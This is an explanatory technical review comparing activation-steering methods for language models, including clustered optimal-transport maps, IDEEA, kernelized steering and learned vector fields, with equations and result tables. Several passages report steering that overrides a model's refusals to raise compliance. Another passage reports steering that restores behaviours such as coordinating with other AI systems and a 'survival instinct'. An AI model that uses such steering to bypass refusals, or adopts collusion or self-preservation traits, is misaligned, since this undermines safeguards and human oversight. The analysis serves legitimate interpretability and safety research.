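The measured benefit of selective maps fitted on last tokens depends on the classifier. On Gemma at strength 3, toxic-bert measured 38% less toxicity with such a map than with last-token DiM, but the offensive-language classifier measured 1% more. On Granite, toxic-bert measured 25% less, which wasn't significant, and the offensive-language classifier measured 2% more. A developer who evaluated these maps with toxic-bert alone could considerably overestimate the benefit.

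Makarov also chose the settings partly based on pilot runs on the same 3,000 prompts used for the final results, which could inflate the gain. The second model and the extra seeds and layers make it unlikely that the whole gain is due to this choice, but a fresh set of prompts would have been a cleaner test.

### Why does a strong regularizer destroy the text?

The selective map works only if its transport plan is fairly sharp. When Makarov changed the regularizer to the median cost, the default in the CHaRS code, and left everything else the same, the text at strength 3 collapsed into repeated fragments or drifted off topic. One of Gemma's continuations consisted mostly of "of", "the" and full stops.

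The collapse shows in distinct-4, which falls as text becomes more repetitive. For the map with the strong regularizer, it was 0.79 on Gemma and 0.82 on Granite at strength 2, and fell to 0.53 and 0.63 at strength 3. For DiM, it was about 0.9 at both strengths.

The other measures, toxicity and perplexity, are misleading here because repeated fragments score well on both. On Gemma, the map's median perplexity fell from 7.0 at strength 2 to 6.5 at strength 3 while the text got worse. On Granite at strength 2, the map with the strong regularizer left 36% less toxicity than the map with the weak one. A researcher who checked only these measures could easily choose the broken map.

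Makarov offers a geometric explanation. A fully blurred plan sends every source cluster to the target mean, so the displacements are

$$D_i=m_T-\mu_i=\Delta-(\mu_i-m_S).$$

The term in brackets is the cluster's offset from the source mean. Each displacement therefore contains $\Delta$ plus a push that cancels what distinguishes the cluster from the others. If the routing weights are close to the occupancies, as they are with a large bandwidth, these extra pushes average out and leave $\Delta$. With a small bandwidth, a token receives mostly the displacements of its nearest clusters, so the extra push remains.

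In the two-cluster example, the fully blurred plan gives the displacements $(2.5,\,2)$ and $(-7.5,\,2)$. At bandwidth 0.1, a token at the small cluster's centroid, $(10,0)$, moves by almost exactly the second displacement. The horizontal part of that displacement has length 7.5, nearly four times the length of $\Delta=(0,2)$, even though the small cluster doesn't need to move horizontally.

The next table shows where the two clusters land if each receives its own displacement.

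| Strength | Sharp plan: large cluster | Sharp plan: small cluster | Blurred plan: large cluster | Blurred plan: small cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (10, 0) | (0, 0) | (10, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 4) | (10, −4) | (2.5, 2) | (2.5, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 8) | (10, −8) | (5, 4) | (−5, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 12) | (10, −12) | (7.5, 6) | (−12.5, 6) |

The blurred plan multiplies the vector from one cluster to the other by $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the strength. The clusters therefore land on the same point at strength 1, swap sides at strength 2, and are still swapped but twice as far apart as they started at strength 3. The sharp plan also overshoots at strengths above 1, but it keeps the clusters in order and 10 units apart horizontally.

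Real token clusters largely separate different kinds of words, so collapsing or reversing their arrangement may remove information that later layers need to generate a sentence. This would fit the results, in which the text begins to degrade at strength 2 and is severely degraded at strength 3.

Makarov's measurements support the geometric part of this explanation. With 32 clusters and the regularizer set to the median cost, the plan is almost fully blurred. Across prompt tokens, the part of the push perpendicular to $\Delta$ then has a median length of 0.72 to 0.94 times the length of $\Delta$, compared with 0.29 to 0.44 for the sharp plan. This perpendicular part is smaller than in the two-cluster example, partly because real tokens receive a blend of displacements.

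Makarov did not test whether this sideways push causes the collapse. One could test this directly by removing the push from the broken map and checking whether the text recovers.

A less sharp transport plan works about as well. With the regularizer at a tenth of the median cost, each source cluster maps to about five or six target clusters instead of two, but the toxicity results are similar and the text is no more repetitive. The failure therefore begins with a regularizer between a tenth of the median cost and the median cost itself.

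### What causes the gain?

The obvious explanation is that the selective map treats tokens differently, but a control casts doubt on it. The no-occupancy map uses the same 32 clusters and the same sharp plan, with a very large bandwidth. All clusters then have nearly equal kernel weights. Since the map also leaves out the occupancies, every token receives almost the same push, the plain average of the displacements:

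$$d(x)\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_i D_i .$$

This average differs from $\Delta$, which weights each displacement by its cluster's occupancy. In the two-cluster example, the sharp plan's displacements are $(0,4)$ and $(0,-4)$, so their plain average is zero and the map wouldn't steer at all. In the two language models, the average differed from $\Delta$ by only 15% to 18% of its length.

The no-occupancy map is almost a single vector, but at strength 2 it left 22% less toxicity than DiM on Gemma and 14% less on Granite. At strength 3, it left 30% less on Gemma and 29% less on Granite.

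Part of the map's gain comes from pushing harder. Along the direction of $\Delta$, its push is about 10% longer than DiM's on Gemma and 4% longer on Granite. We can estimate the effect of this extra length from DiM's results. On Gemma, raising DiM's strength from 3 to about 3.7 cuts toxicity by 39%, so raising it by 10%, to 3.3, should cut toxicity by roughly 19%. The same calculation gives about 8% for Granite. The map's actual gains were 30% on Gemma and 29% on Granite, so its slightly different direction probably helps as well, especially on Granite.

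The fluency results agree with this estimate. Comparing the methods at matched toxicity removes any advantage that comes only from stronger steering. In that comparison, the no-occupancy map's perplexity was 2% to 8% lower than DiM's, but the difference was significant only on Granite at strength 3.

At strengths 2 and 3, the selective map reduced toxicity more than the no-occupancy map on Granite, but not on Gemma. On Granite, the gap between the two maps was 15% of DiM's toxicity at strength 2 and 32% at strength 3. On Gemma, they didn't differ significantly at these strengths, and the no-occupancy map was slightly better at strength 1. By ToxiGen's scores on Gemma, the no-occupancy map left 25% less toxicity than DiM at both strengths 2 and 3, while the selective map left 12% and 21% less. At matched toxicity, though, the selective map was more fluent on Gemma at strength 3.

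A better single vector could therefore explain most of the reduction in toxicity on Gemma. On Granite, the selective map has a further effect, but this could still come from its average push rather than from treating tokens differently.

### Which tokens does the selective map push?

Makarov divided the prompt tokens into classes and measured how far the map pushes each class along $\Delta$. Compared with DiM, the map pushes words that are unusually common in toxic comments only 1% to 6% farther, and function words and punctuation 11% to 17% less. If the map worked by targeting toxic words, it should push them much farther than DiM does.

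The map also gives each token its own push perpendicular to $\Delta$, typically 0.3 to 0.4 times the length of $\Delta$. Averaged over all prompt tokens, its push along $\Delta$ is only 85% to 93% of DiM's, yet it removes more toxicity. Unlike the no-occupancy map, it doesn't achieve this by pushing harder along $\Delta$.

The weaker push on function words might help fluency, and the sideways push might move toxic words toward suitable replacements. Both ideas are plausible, but these measurements only describe the push. Makarov did not remove or randomize any parts of it to see which ones matter.

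### Which controls are missing?

The selective map and the no-occupancy map differ in both bandwidth and the use of occupancies. A map with a small bandwidth and no occupancies would help separate the two effects, but Makarov did not run one.

Even that map wouldn't settle the question, because a small bandwidth changes the average push as well as how much the push varies. On the prompts, the selective map's average push differs from $\Delta$ by 17% to 22% of its length. The most useful control would be to add this average push to every token as a single vector. If that worked as well as the selective map, there would be no need to route tokens. Makarov lists this among the controls not run.

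The opposite test would keep the average push but shuffle the tokens' deviations from it, so that each token gets another token's deviation. If the shuffled map worked as well as the original, the match between tokens and pushes wouldn't matter. If it did much worse, that would be good evidence that the match matters.

### Is optimal transport necessary?

Makarov compared the sharp plan only with more blurred ones. The results show that a badly blurred plan can ruin the selective map, but they don't show that a sharp plan has to come from optimal transport. Sending each toxic cluster to the nearest non-toxic one might work just as well, and so might the one-to-one pairing in *IDEEA* (2026), another clustered method.

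An even simpler method would group similar toxic and non-toxic tokens together and compute a separate difference of means for each group. Makarov did not try any of these alternatives, or a random plan with the correct cluster sizes.

Abdullaev and colleagues did compare different pairings on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but for refusal rather than toxicity and with the ordinary CHaRS routing.

| Pairing | Compliance with 5 clusters | Best compliance with 2 to 15 clusters | Best number of clusters |
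|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 95.19% | 95.19% | 5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.92% | 94.23% | 7 |
| Uniform | 42.31% | 87.50% | 8 |

Optimal transport performed best with five clusters and had a large lead there, but that lead shrinks to one request when each pairing uses its own best number of clusters. Its lead over DiM is also small, at four requests out of 104.

The advantage over DiM may be smaller on new requests. Abdullaev and colleagues tried 14 numbers of clusters for each pairing and reported the highest score on the test requests themselves, and the highest of 14 noisy scores tends to be too high. Comparing methods at only one number of clusters can also be unreliable, since nearest-neighbour pairing did 17 percentage points better with its best number than with five.

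Uniform pairing is a poor approximation of a blurred transport plan because it gives every target cluster the same share, whatever its size. Its displacements therefore need not average to $\Delta$. In the two-cluster example, it sends both source clusters to $(5,0)$, halfway between the target centroids. The displacements are $(5,0)$ and $(-5,0)$, both perpendicular to $\Delta$, which is vertical. A fully blurred transport plan weights target clusters by their occupancies, so its displacements still average to $\Delta$. The low score for uniform pairing may therefore come from ignoring the sizes of the target clusters rather than from spreading the mass too widely.

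Nearest-neighbour pairing doesn't account for these sizes either. When it does worse than optimal transport, the reason could be that transport keeps the correct totals, that it matches nearby clusters, or both. A random plan with the correct totals would help separate these explanations, since it keeps the average displacement at $\Delta$ but doesn't depend on the distances.

Optimal transport is therefore a reasonable way to pair clusters, though neither study shows that it is necessary. It seems less sensitive than nearest-neighbour pairing to a poorly chosen number of clusters.

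### Does the gain survive quantization?

Developers often quantize a language model's weights, storing them in fewer bits to save memory. The models in these experiments normally use 16 bits per weight, but Makarov also tested them with 8 bits (INT8) and 4 bits (NF4). Quantization rounds the weights, which changes the hidden states, so a steering map fitted on the original model might push the quantized one in the wrong direction.

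*Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) computed steering vectors at each precision in several models and found that they remained very similar under both INT8 and NF4 quantization. A clustered map has more parts that could change than a single vector does, including its centroids, transport plan and routing weights.

In Makarov's experiments, NF4 shifted the average activations of the fitting texts by 7% to 11% of their length, and INT8 by 2% to 3%. NF4 also made the unsteered models more toxic, by 12% on Granite and 8% on Gemma, although the increase on Gemma wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. When Makarov refitted the selective map on the NF4 models, its average push changed by 11% to 16%, up to 1.4 times as much as DiM's vector did.

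These changes barely affected the selective map's advantage over DiM. In the next table, a transferred map is one that Makarov fitted on the original model and applied to the quantized one. A refitted map is fitted on the quantized model's activations. Each number compares the selective map with DiM under the same conditions.

| Model and strength | Original 16-bit model | Transferred to INT8 | Transferred to NF4 | Refitted on NF4 |
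|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, strength 2 | −16% | −15% | −13% | −20% |
| Gemma, strength 3 | −39% | −29% | −46% | −36% |
| Granite, strength 2 | −29% | −25% | −24% | −25% |
| Granite, strength 3 | −61% | −60% | −56% | −57% |

All of these differences are significant after correction. At strength 3, the selective map removed 88% to 92% of the toxicity that each quantized model produced without steering. INT8 is the less demanding test because it hardly changed the models.

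Transferring a map also appears to work about as well as refitting it. On NF4, Makarov compared the two for DiM, the CHaRS defaults and the selective map, at three strengths on both models. None of the 18 differences in toxicity was significant after correction. Transfer could still add a little toxicity, since the confidence intervals include increases of up to 14% of the toxicity that DiM leaves on the original model. The transferred selective map also produced more repetitive text than the refitted one in one case, on Granite at strength 2.

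For the no-occupancy map, however, the refitted version left significantly more toxicity than the transferred one in four of six comparisons. This may be due to an unlucky fit rather than quantization, because Makarov refitted each map only once and, without occupancies, nothing keeps the average push close to $\Delta$. In maps of this kind with a bandwidth of 1, changing only the k-means seed on the original model changed the average push by 12% to 29%. The no-occupancy map's gain over DiM on the original model could therefore also change with another seed.

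## What changes if the method picks one cluster's direction instead of blending them?

CHaRS blends the displacements of all the source clusters, so a token between two clusters gets a mix of their displacements. IDEEA instead picks one cluster's direction and ignores the others. An older method, Adaptive Activation Steering, also builds a direction for each cluster, but it adds them all together.

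Both methods edit attention heads instead of the residual stream. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head produces a short vector, with 128 numbers in Llama 2 7B, and the layer adds the heads' combined output to the residual stream.

### Adaptive Activation Steering: one score per cluster

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, tried to make models answer more truthfully. They abbreviate their method as ACT, but it is unrelated to Activation Transport (AcT). They used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, each of which comes with several true and several false answers, so every question has its own difference between target and source. The method has four steps:

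1. For each question, average the last-token activations of the true answers and subtract the average for the false ones.
2. Run k-means on these differences. The main experiments used three clusters.
3. For each cluster, train a linear classifier (a probe) at every head to score how truthful an activation looks, from 0 to 1. Keep the 24 heads where the probe is most accurate.
4. During generation, add every cluster's vector at its chosen heads, and make it longer the less truthful the activation looks to that cluster's probe.

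If $x$ is a head's activation, $t_c(x)$ the score from cluster $c$'s probe and $v_c$ its vector, the push in the main experiments is

$$d(x)=\sum_c\big(1-t_c(x)\big)\,v_c .$$

The scores measure how truthful the activation looks, not which cluster it belongs to. In the two-cluster example, the vectors would be $(0,4)$ and $(0,-4)$. Within each cluster, source and target points differ only in height, so both probes depend only on height. Both source centroids have height 0, where the two probes give the same score by symmetry, so the vectors cancel and neither cluster moves. Real directions for truthfulness probably have more in common than these two, but the formula still cannot select between them.

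Wang and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on LLaMA-7B. The main score combines truthfulness with informativeness, because a model that always answers "I have no comment" is truthful but useless.

| Version | Truthful and informative | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.1% | 25.3% |
| One vector, fixed strength | 27.6% | 27.7% |
| One vector, adaptive strength | 29.7% | 28.3% |
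| Several vectors, fixed strength | 40.4% | 28.6% |
| Several vectors, adaptive strength | 42.3% | 28.8% |

Using several vectors at a fixed strength accounts for about 13 of the 15 points gained over the single vector, and adapting the strength to the input adds about two more. When the strength is fixed, the formula adds the same sum of vectors to every input, which amounts to one global vector at each head, so those 13 points don't depend on the input. They may come from better directions or from editing more heads, since each cluster chooses its own 24.

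A larger push is a less likely explanation. The full method changed the model's next-token predictions slightly less than the single vector did, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.24 compared with 0.27. However, Wang and colleagues did not report this measure for several vectors at fixed strength, so the adaptive scores may be keeping the divergence low.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The automatic judge rated 24% of answers as true without steering and 58% with it, while human experts rated 23% and 48% as true. Multiple-choice accuracy, which doesn't need a judge, was only about one point higher than with a single vector.

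Other methods also cluster differences instead of positions. Kayan and Zhang (2025), in *Prototype-Based Dynamic Steering for Large Language Models*, cluster the differences between activations from prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning. They then project each input's hidden state onto the resulting directions, which again gives a blend. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) groups partly finished reasoning by hidden state, then clusters the useful directions within each group, because averaging them would erase the distinctions between them. CHaRS and IDEEA can't represent several directions within a group, because they give each source cluster only one.

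### IDEEA: one direction per head

*IDEEA* clusters positions, as CHaRS does, but pairs the clusters differently and doesn't blend. At each head, k-means divides the source and target activations into the same number of clusters, between two and six. The method then pairs each source cluster with a different target cluster. If $\tau(i)$ is the partner of source cluster $i$, the directions are $v_i=\nu_{\tau(i)}-\mu_i$, and the method chooses the pairing that maximizes

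$$\sum_{i<j}\frac{v_i^\top v_j}{\|v_i\|\,\|v_j\|},$$

the sum of the cosine similarities between all pairs of directions. This is a quadratic assignment problem, which is very hard for many clusters, but six clusters allow only 720 pairings, so a computer can try them all.

The objective favors directions that agree, on the assumption that they all represent the same concept, while transport favors short moves. These criteria can conflict when clusters need very different displacements. In the two-cluster example, the correct pairing gives $(0,4)$ and $(0,-4)$, with a cosine similarity of −1. The crossed pairing gives $(10,-4)$ and $(-10,4)$, also with −1, so the objective doesn't favor either pairing. If the small target cluster were at $(10,-3)$, the crossed pairing would score higher, at −0.996, and be selected, although it moves both clusters more than 10 units. The objective is more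 reasonable when the needed displacements differ only moderately.

For larger numbers of clusters, the paper proposes comparing each direction with the average direction instead, which makes the problem easy to solve exactly. This average generally equals the difference of means only if both sides have the same number of clusters and the clusters on each side are the same size, but the paper states only the first condition. In the two-cluster example, the plain average of the correct directions is zero, while $\Delta$ is $(0,2)$.

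During generation, IDEEA picks one direction per head using one of two rules. The nearest-cluster rule finds the closest centroid, source or target, and uses the direction of its pair. The min-perp rule picks the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to the activation $x$,

$$\Big\|v-\frac{x^\top v}{\|x\|^2}\,x\Big\|,$$

to preserve as much of the activation's original direction as possible. This component has the same length for $v$ and $-v$, so min-perp can't choose between the opposite pushes in the two-cluster example. Nearest-cluster selection can, provided that the pairing is correct.

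IDEEA edits only the heads whose activations best separate the two sets. The size of each edit depends only on the strength and the typical spread of the head's activations, as in Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), an earlier method with one fixed vector per head. The distance between the paired centroids therefore doesn't affect how far an activation moves.

### One-to-one pairs or split clusters?

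Unlike a one-to-one assignment, a transport plan is constrained by how many points each cluster contains. This difference disappears if all clusters on both sides are equally large, because at least one optimal plan is then a one-to-one assignment. IDEEA could still choose different pairs, since it doesn't minimize distance.

When the source and target clusters differ in size, a transport plan may have to split a cluster. Suppose again that the target occupancies in the two-cluster example are 0.6 and 0.4, and the source occupancies are still 0.75 and 0.25. Assigning each cluster to its nearest target moves the large one to $(0,4)$ and the small one to $(10,-4)$. Both land on a target centroid, but the mean of the moved points is $(2.5,\,2)$, not the target mean of $(4,\,0.8)$. The transport plan gives the correct mean by splitting the large cluster, but CHaRS then moves that cluster's centroid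 to $(2,\,2.4)$, where there is no target cluster.

It isn't obvious which of these is better for steering. Matching the proportions of the target clusters matters if they reflect how the model should behave, but they often depend on which texts the researchers collected. If the non-toxic comments happen to include many about sport, that is little reason to move a larger share of the toxic comments toward sport.

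One-to-one assignment is riskier when k-means produces a tiny cluster of outliers. If two source clusters are equally large and the two target clusters contain 99% and 1% of the points, the assignment must send half of the source set to the outliers, whereas a transport plan sends only 1% of it there.

### What happens between two clusters?

In the two-cluster example with the sharp plan, a token at $(5,0)$ is halfway between the source centroids. Blending gives it a push of $(0,2)$, the same as DiM. Under hard selection, the push jumps from $(0,4)$ to $(0,-4)$ as the token crosses the midpoint. The table gives only the vertical part of the push, where positive means up, because the horizontal part is always zero.

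| Token | Blending, bandwidth 1 | Blending, bandwidth 0.1 | Hard selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 2.93 | 4.00 | 4 |
| (4.9, 0) | 2.12 | 2.96 | 4 |
| (5, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4 or −4 |
| (5.1, 0) | 1.88 | 0.59 | −4 |
| (6, 0) | 0.65 | −3.99 | −4 |

Hard selection moves the tokens at $(4.9,0)$ and $(5.1,0)$, which start 0.2 units apart, to positions about 8 units apart. At strength 3, they end up 24 units apart. Small changes in a hidden state can therefore have large effects. Quantization, a different k-means seed, or an edit at an earlier layer could switch a token to a different direction. *IDEEA* acknowledges that earlier edits shift the activations that later heads receive, so the fitted clusters may no longer suit those activations.

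The blended direction changes smoothly with a token's activation, but it can suit neither cluster. The token at $(5,0)$ lands at $(5,2)$, far from both target centroids. With a bandwidth of 1, even the token at $(6,0)$ moves up, although it is closer to the small cluster, whose direction points down. A smaller bandwidth mostly fixes this and brings blending close to hard selection.

Neither method is clearly better for tokens between the clusters. If the clusters have the same shape, a token at $(5,0)$ has a 75% chance of belonging to the large one. Blending then gives the same errors as DiM at strength 1, with an average error of 3 and an average squared error of 12. Always choosing the large cluster's direction gives the same errors as DiM at strength 2, with a lower average error of 2 but a higher average squared error of 16. Blending is better if large errors are especially harmful, and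 selection is better if a half-correct push achieves little.

The boundary matters less if few tokens are near it. With the CHaRS defaults for toxicity, Makarov found that a typical token's squared distances to the four centroids differ by at most about a quarter of their median. If distances are this similar for other clusters too, many tokens would be almost as close to another centroid as to the one hard selection picks. A clean test would change only the routing and keep the clusters, pairing and strength fixed, but neither *IDEEA* nor Makarov's study includes one.

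### How well does IDEEA work?

*IDEEA* tests six instruction-tuned models on TruthfulQA and compares its method with four others, but not with CHaRS or any other clustered method. Three of the four add fixed vectors: ITI, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), and a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break activations into interpretable features. The fourth, Spectral Editing of Activations (SEA), applies the same projections to every hidden state, but the resulting change depends on the state.

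The table gives the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness, where 1 is perfect. It leaves out the autoencoder, which was available for only three models and scored lower than no steering on all three.

| Model | No steering | ITI | CAA | SEA | IDEEA, min-perp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.567 | 0.509 | 0.757 | 0.873 | 0.785 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.706 | 0.752 | 0.747 | 0.835 | 0.792 |
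| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.704 | 0.727 | 0.815 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.585 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.749 | 0.749 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.279 | 0.463 | 0.294 | 0.271 | 0.572 |

Min-perp improved on the unsteered models by 34% on average, nearest-cluster selection by 29%, SEA by 17% and ITI by 16%. One of the two forms of IDEEA scored best on four models, and SEA scored best on the other two.

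The average depends heavily on Gemma 2 2B, where the score more than doubled from a very low starting point. On the other five models, min-perp improved the score by 20% on average and SEA improved it by 21%. The abstract also reports an average gain of 9.9% over the best input-independent baseline. If SEA counts as a baseline, this can't be an average over all six models, because SEA beat min-perp by a wide margin on Llama 2.

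Three further tests on Llama 3 8B gave mixed results. In a game about dividing money, the researchers steered the model toward four social traits. Nearest-cluster selection raised the trait scores by 292% on average, ITI by 269% and min-perp by 262%. These numbers are less reliable than the TruthfulQA results because the researchers chose the settings using the same responses they scored. In a test of turning left-leaning opinions into right-leaning ones, min-perp succeeded 51% of the time and CAA 46%.

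In the toxicity test, the model responded safely to 74% of malicious prompts without steering, 79% with either ITI or min-perp, and 85% with nearest-cluster selection. The autoencoder's single direction did best, at 92%. One global vector can outperform input-dependent selection, although the same kind of vector failed on TruthfulQA.

### Does choosing by input explain the gain?

Besides depending on the input, IDEEA has more directions available than ITI and more settings to tune. The team tried nine combinations of strength and number of heads for ITI, and tried each of these with five different numbers of clusters for IDEEA, making 45 in total. On TruthfulQA, the team chose the settings on one part of the test questions and scored them on another, so the larger search shouldn't inflate IDEEA's scores through luck alone. But the larger search still gives IDEEA more chances to find a setting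 that suits the model.

ITI's range of strengths was also too narrow for a fair comparison on some models. On Llama 2, ITI did best at the lowest strength tried, but still scored below the unsteered model's 0.567. A strength close to zero would have kept the score near that baseline. On three other models, ITI did best at the highest strength tried, so stronger steering might have helped.

The researchers suggest that a fixed vector tends to push chat models into refusing to answer, and that choosing a direction for each input avoids this. Their Llama 2 results only partly support this. Refusals fell from 37% without steering to 31% with ITI, though uninformative answers of all kinds rose from 37% to 45%. Min-perp reduced refusals to 8%, but CAA, which adds the same vector to every input, also reduced them, to 15%, so avoiding refusals doesn't require choosing a direction for each input.

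A test of the pairing gives somewhat better evidence that the method's structure matters. The tested version finds the source and target centroids nearest each activation, without pairing clusters in advance, and moves the activation along the vector between them. It scored lower than nearest-cluster selection on all six models, by 0.033 on average. But it still beat ITI by about 0.037 on average, so it kept roughly half of nearest-cluster selection's advantage over ITI. The team didn't compare its pairing with optimal transport or with a random one-to-one pairing.

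Both versions in that test choose a direction based on the input, so comparing them can't show whether choosing this way helps. The test lacks a control that picks a direction at random from the same set for each input. If random picks worked equally well, the advantage would come from the directions themselves rather than from matching them to inputs. Another useful control would find the best single direction in the set on development questions and use it for every input. Min-perp and nearest-cluster selection use quite different criteria, yet both beat ITI on average. The team doesn't report how often the two methods pick the same direction for an activation. If they often differ, the exact choice may matter less than having good directions to choose from.

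## Can the push depend on the input without clusters?

A push can vary between hidden states without k-means or a table of matched clusters. Several methods define a score that is high near the target set and low near the source set, then move each hidden state in the direction that raises the score fastest. Others keep one vector and vary only how strongly, or whether, they apply it.

### Kernelized steering

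Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, compare a hidden state with the individual examples instead of with centroids. Their method, KAS, scores a hidden state by its average similarity to the target examples minus its average similarity to the source examples:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{|X_T|}\sum_{y\in X_T}k(x,y)-\frac{1}{|X_S|}\sum_{y\in X_S}k(x,y),\qquad k(x,y)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\rho^2}\Big).$$

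The similarity $k$, called a kernel, is 1 for identical points and falls toward 0 with distance. The width $\rho$ sets how fast it falls, and the default is the median distance between points in the two sets combined. The gradient of the score is

$$\nabla f(x)=\frac{1}{\rho^2}\Big[\frac{1}{|X_T|}\sum_{y\in X_T}k(x,y)(y-x)-\frac{1}{|X_S|}\sum_{y\in X_S}k(x,y)(y-x)\Big].$$

Each target example pulls the hidden state toward itself and each source example pushes it away, with nearer examples counting for more. KAS scales the resulting gradient to length one and uses it as the push $d(x)$, so the strength $\alpha$ is the distance moved. KAS usually takes a single step. If the kernel is the plain product $x^\top y$, the gradient is $\Delta$ for every $x$, which gives DiM.

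In the two-cluster example, the median distance is 4 if we treat each cluster as a tight group around its centroid. With $\rho=4$, the push is about $(-0.02,\,1.00)$ at the large source centroid and $(0.24,\,-0.97)$ at the small one. At strength 4, both centroids land within 1 unit of their targets, although KAS doesn't identify or pair the clusters.

KAS can also work when DiM gives no steering direction. If both clusters in each set had occupancy 0.5, the two means would be equal, so $\Delta$ would be zero, but KAS would still push one cluster up and the other down. This is because $f$ is, up to scale, the witness function of a statistical test for whether two samples come from the same distribution. With this kernel and unlimited data, the score is zero everywhere only if the two distributions are identical. However, a nonzero score doesn't guarantee a useful push at every point.

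Other kernels give other pushes. With $k(x,y)=(x^\top y+c)^2$, the gradient is

$$2(M_T-M_S)\,x+2c\,\Delta,$$

where $M_S$ and $M_T$ are the averages of $yy^\top$ over each set. This push uses only means and second moments, as the affine map between Gaussians does, so it can't follow more complicated arrangements of clusters.

Unlike CHaRS, KAS doesn't require choosing a number of clusters, a pairing or a regularizer. However, it needs every example at generation time and must compute each token's distance to all of them (256 in the refusal experiments). It also relies on these distances being informative for every token it edits. If a hidden state is far from all the examples, the raw gradient almost vanishes, but KAS rescales it to full length, so a very weak signal determines the direction of a full-sized push.

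### How KAS compares with CHaRS

Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues tested KAS, CHaRS and DiM on the same refusal task. The test isn't independent, because Laziz Abdullaev is the first author of both the KAS and CHaRS papers. For each method, they chose the layer and strength on 39 validation requests, with a limit on how much steering could raise perplexity on ordinary text. The table gives the compliance rate on 100 other requests. The CHaRS scores are averages over three k-means seeds.

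| Model | DiM | CHaRS | KAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 92.3% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76% | 77.3% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 95.0% | 94% |

CHaRS leads DiM by about one point on each model, or one request in 100, and its scores varied between seeds by about as much. Its lead on Qwen was larger in the original test by Abdullaev and colleagues. That test used the same requests for tuning and scoring, but the two studies also differ in their data and perplexity limit.

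KAS scores five points higher than DiM on Qwen and ten points higher on Gemma, and the two tie on Llama. A score near 80% on 100 requests has a standard error of about four points, so chance could explain part of even the ten-point lead on Gemma.

The side effects were mixed. Averaged over five shortened benchmarks, CHaRS and KAS each scored 1 to 5 points higher than DiM. But perplexity on ordinary text was 18% higher with CHaRS than with DiM on Qwen and 27% higher on Llama, which is surprising because both methods had to meet the same limit on the validation texts. KAS's perplexity stayed within 6% of DiM's on all three models.

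The same paper compares the methods on multiple-choice questions with Gemma-2-9B. A system prompt discouraged each behaviour, and steering had to restore it. The numbers are the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour.

| Behaviour | No steering | DiM | CHaRS | KAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AI systems | 8.7% | 39.5% | 35.6% | 40.2% |
| Corrigibility | 0.1% | 33.8% | 38.8% | 43.5% |
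| Hallucination | 24.0% | 44.0% | 25.8% | 55.0% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 1.3% | 49.6% | 51.0% | 58.5% |

CHaRS did better than DiM on two behaviours and worse on the other two, and it barely affected hallucination. KAS did best on all four. No method changed sycophancy or the survival instinct by more than about half a point, so a push that depends on the input doesn't always change a trait when a fixed vector fails to. Each behaviour had only 50 test questions.

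KAS did better than the other method on the tasks tested, but these results don't show why. As with Makarov's selective map, applying the average KAS push to every input as a single vector might work nearly as well as KAS itself.

KAS also seems to depend on many individual examples. Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues tried an approximation that takes less computation because it represents the kernel with 64 randomly chosen examples. Compliance fell from 96% to 22% on Qwen, from 86% to 55% on Gemma and from 94% to 3% on Llama. On the multiple-choice questions, the approximation did better than full KAS for corrigibility, with 51.8%, and slightly worse for hallucination. Each version used the layer and strength that worked best for it on the validation data, so the drop in compliance doesn't measure the approximation error alone. Random examples are also cruder summaries than centroids, and CHaRS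 reached its scores with far fewer points to compare against.

The team also tested Curveball, which uses no clusters and steers in a curved low-dimensional space found with a kernel version of PCA. Compliance was at most 2% on all three models. Curveball's developers had used 1,500 to 2,000 examples, so the 256 used here may have been too few.

### Learning the score

Steering vector fields replace the fixed formula for the score with a small neural network. In *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, Li, Li and Huang (2026) train the network to give positive scores to hidden states from answers that show a trait and negative scores to those from the opposite answers. The push is the gradient of the score with respect to the hidden state.

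A linear score has the same gradient everywhere, so it gives one global vector. A curved score can do more. In the two-cluster example, write a hidden state as $(a,b)$ and take

$$f(a,b)=b\,(5-a)-10,\qquad \nabla f=(-b,\;5-a).$$

This score is −10 at both source centroids and 10 at both target centroids, so it separates sets that no straight line can separate. Its gradient is $(0,5)$ at the large source centroid and $(0,-5)$ at the small one. The gradient is zero at $(5,0)$, where CHaRS and DiM both push up by 2.

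The method assumes that the direction in which the score rises fastest is also the one that changes behaviour. Training only tests whether the score has the right sign on the examples, so a network can separate the two sets using a feature that later layers ignore.

Before training any network, Li and colleagues tried a simpler version that finds the 64 target examples nearest to the current hidden state and moves the state toward their average. On Llama-2-7B, this raised accuracy more than a fixed vector of the same length for corrigibility and for coordinating with other AI systems, but neither method worked for narcissism.

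They attributed such failures to traits being spread over several layers, so the full method trains one scoring function for all the edited layers. It normalizes the hidden states, projects them into a shared space with far fewer dimensions, and applies a learned scale and shift for each layer. One network then scores the result, and the gradients of that score give the push at each edited layer.

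On seven traits, Llama-2-7B answered 87% of questions with the desired option under the full method, compared with 52% without steering and 64% with fixed vectors at the same layers. On Qwen3-14B, the figures were 85%, 60% and 67%. The full method moved 82% of questions in the right direction on Llama-2-7B and 80% on Qwen3-14B, while the fixed vectors moved 54% and 52%. On several traits, the fixed vectors moved almost exactly half of the questions in the right direction, as would happen if they mostly made the model favour one answer letter.

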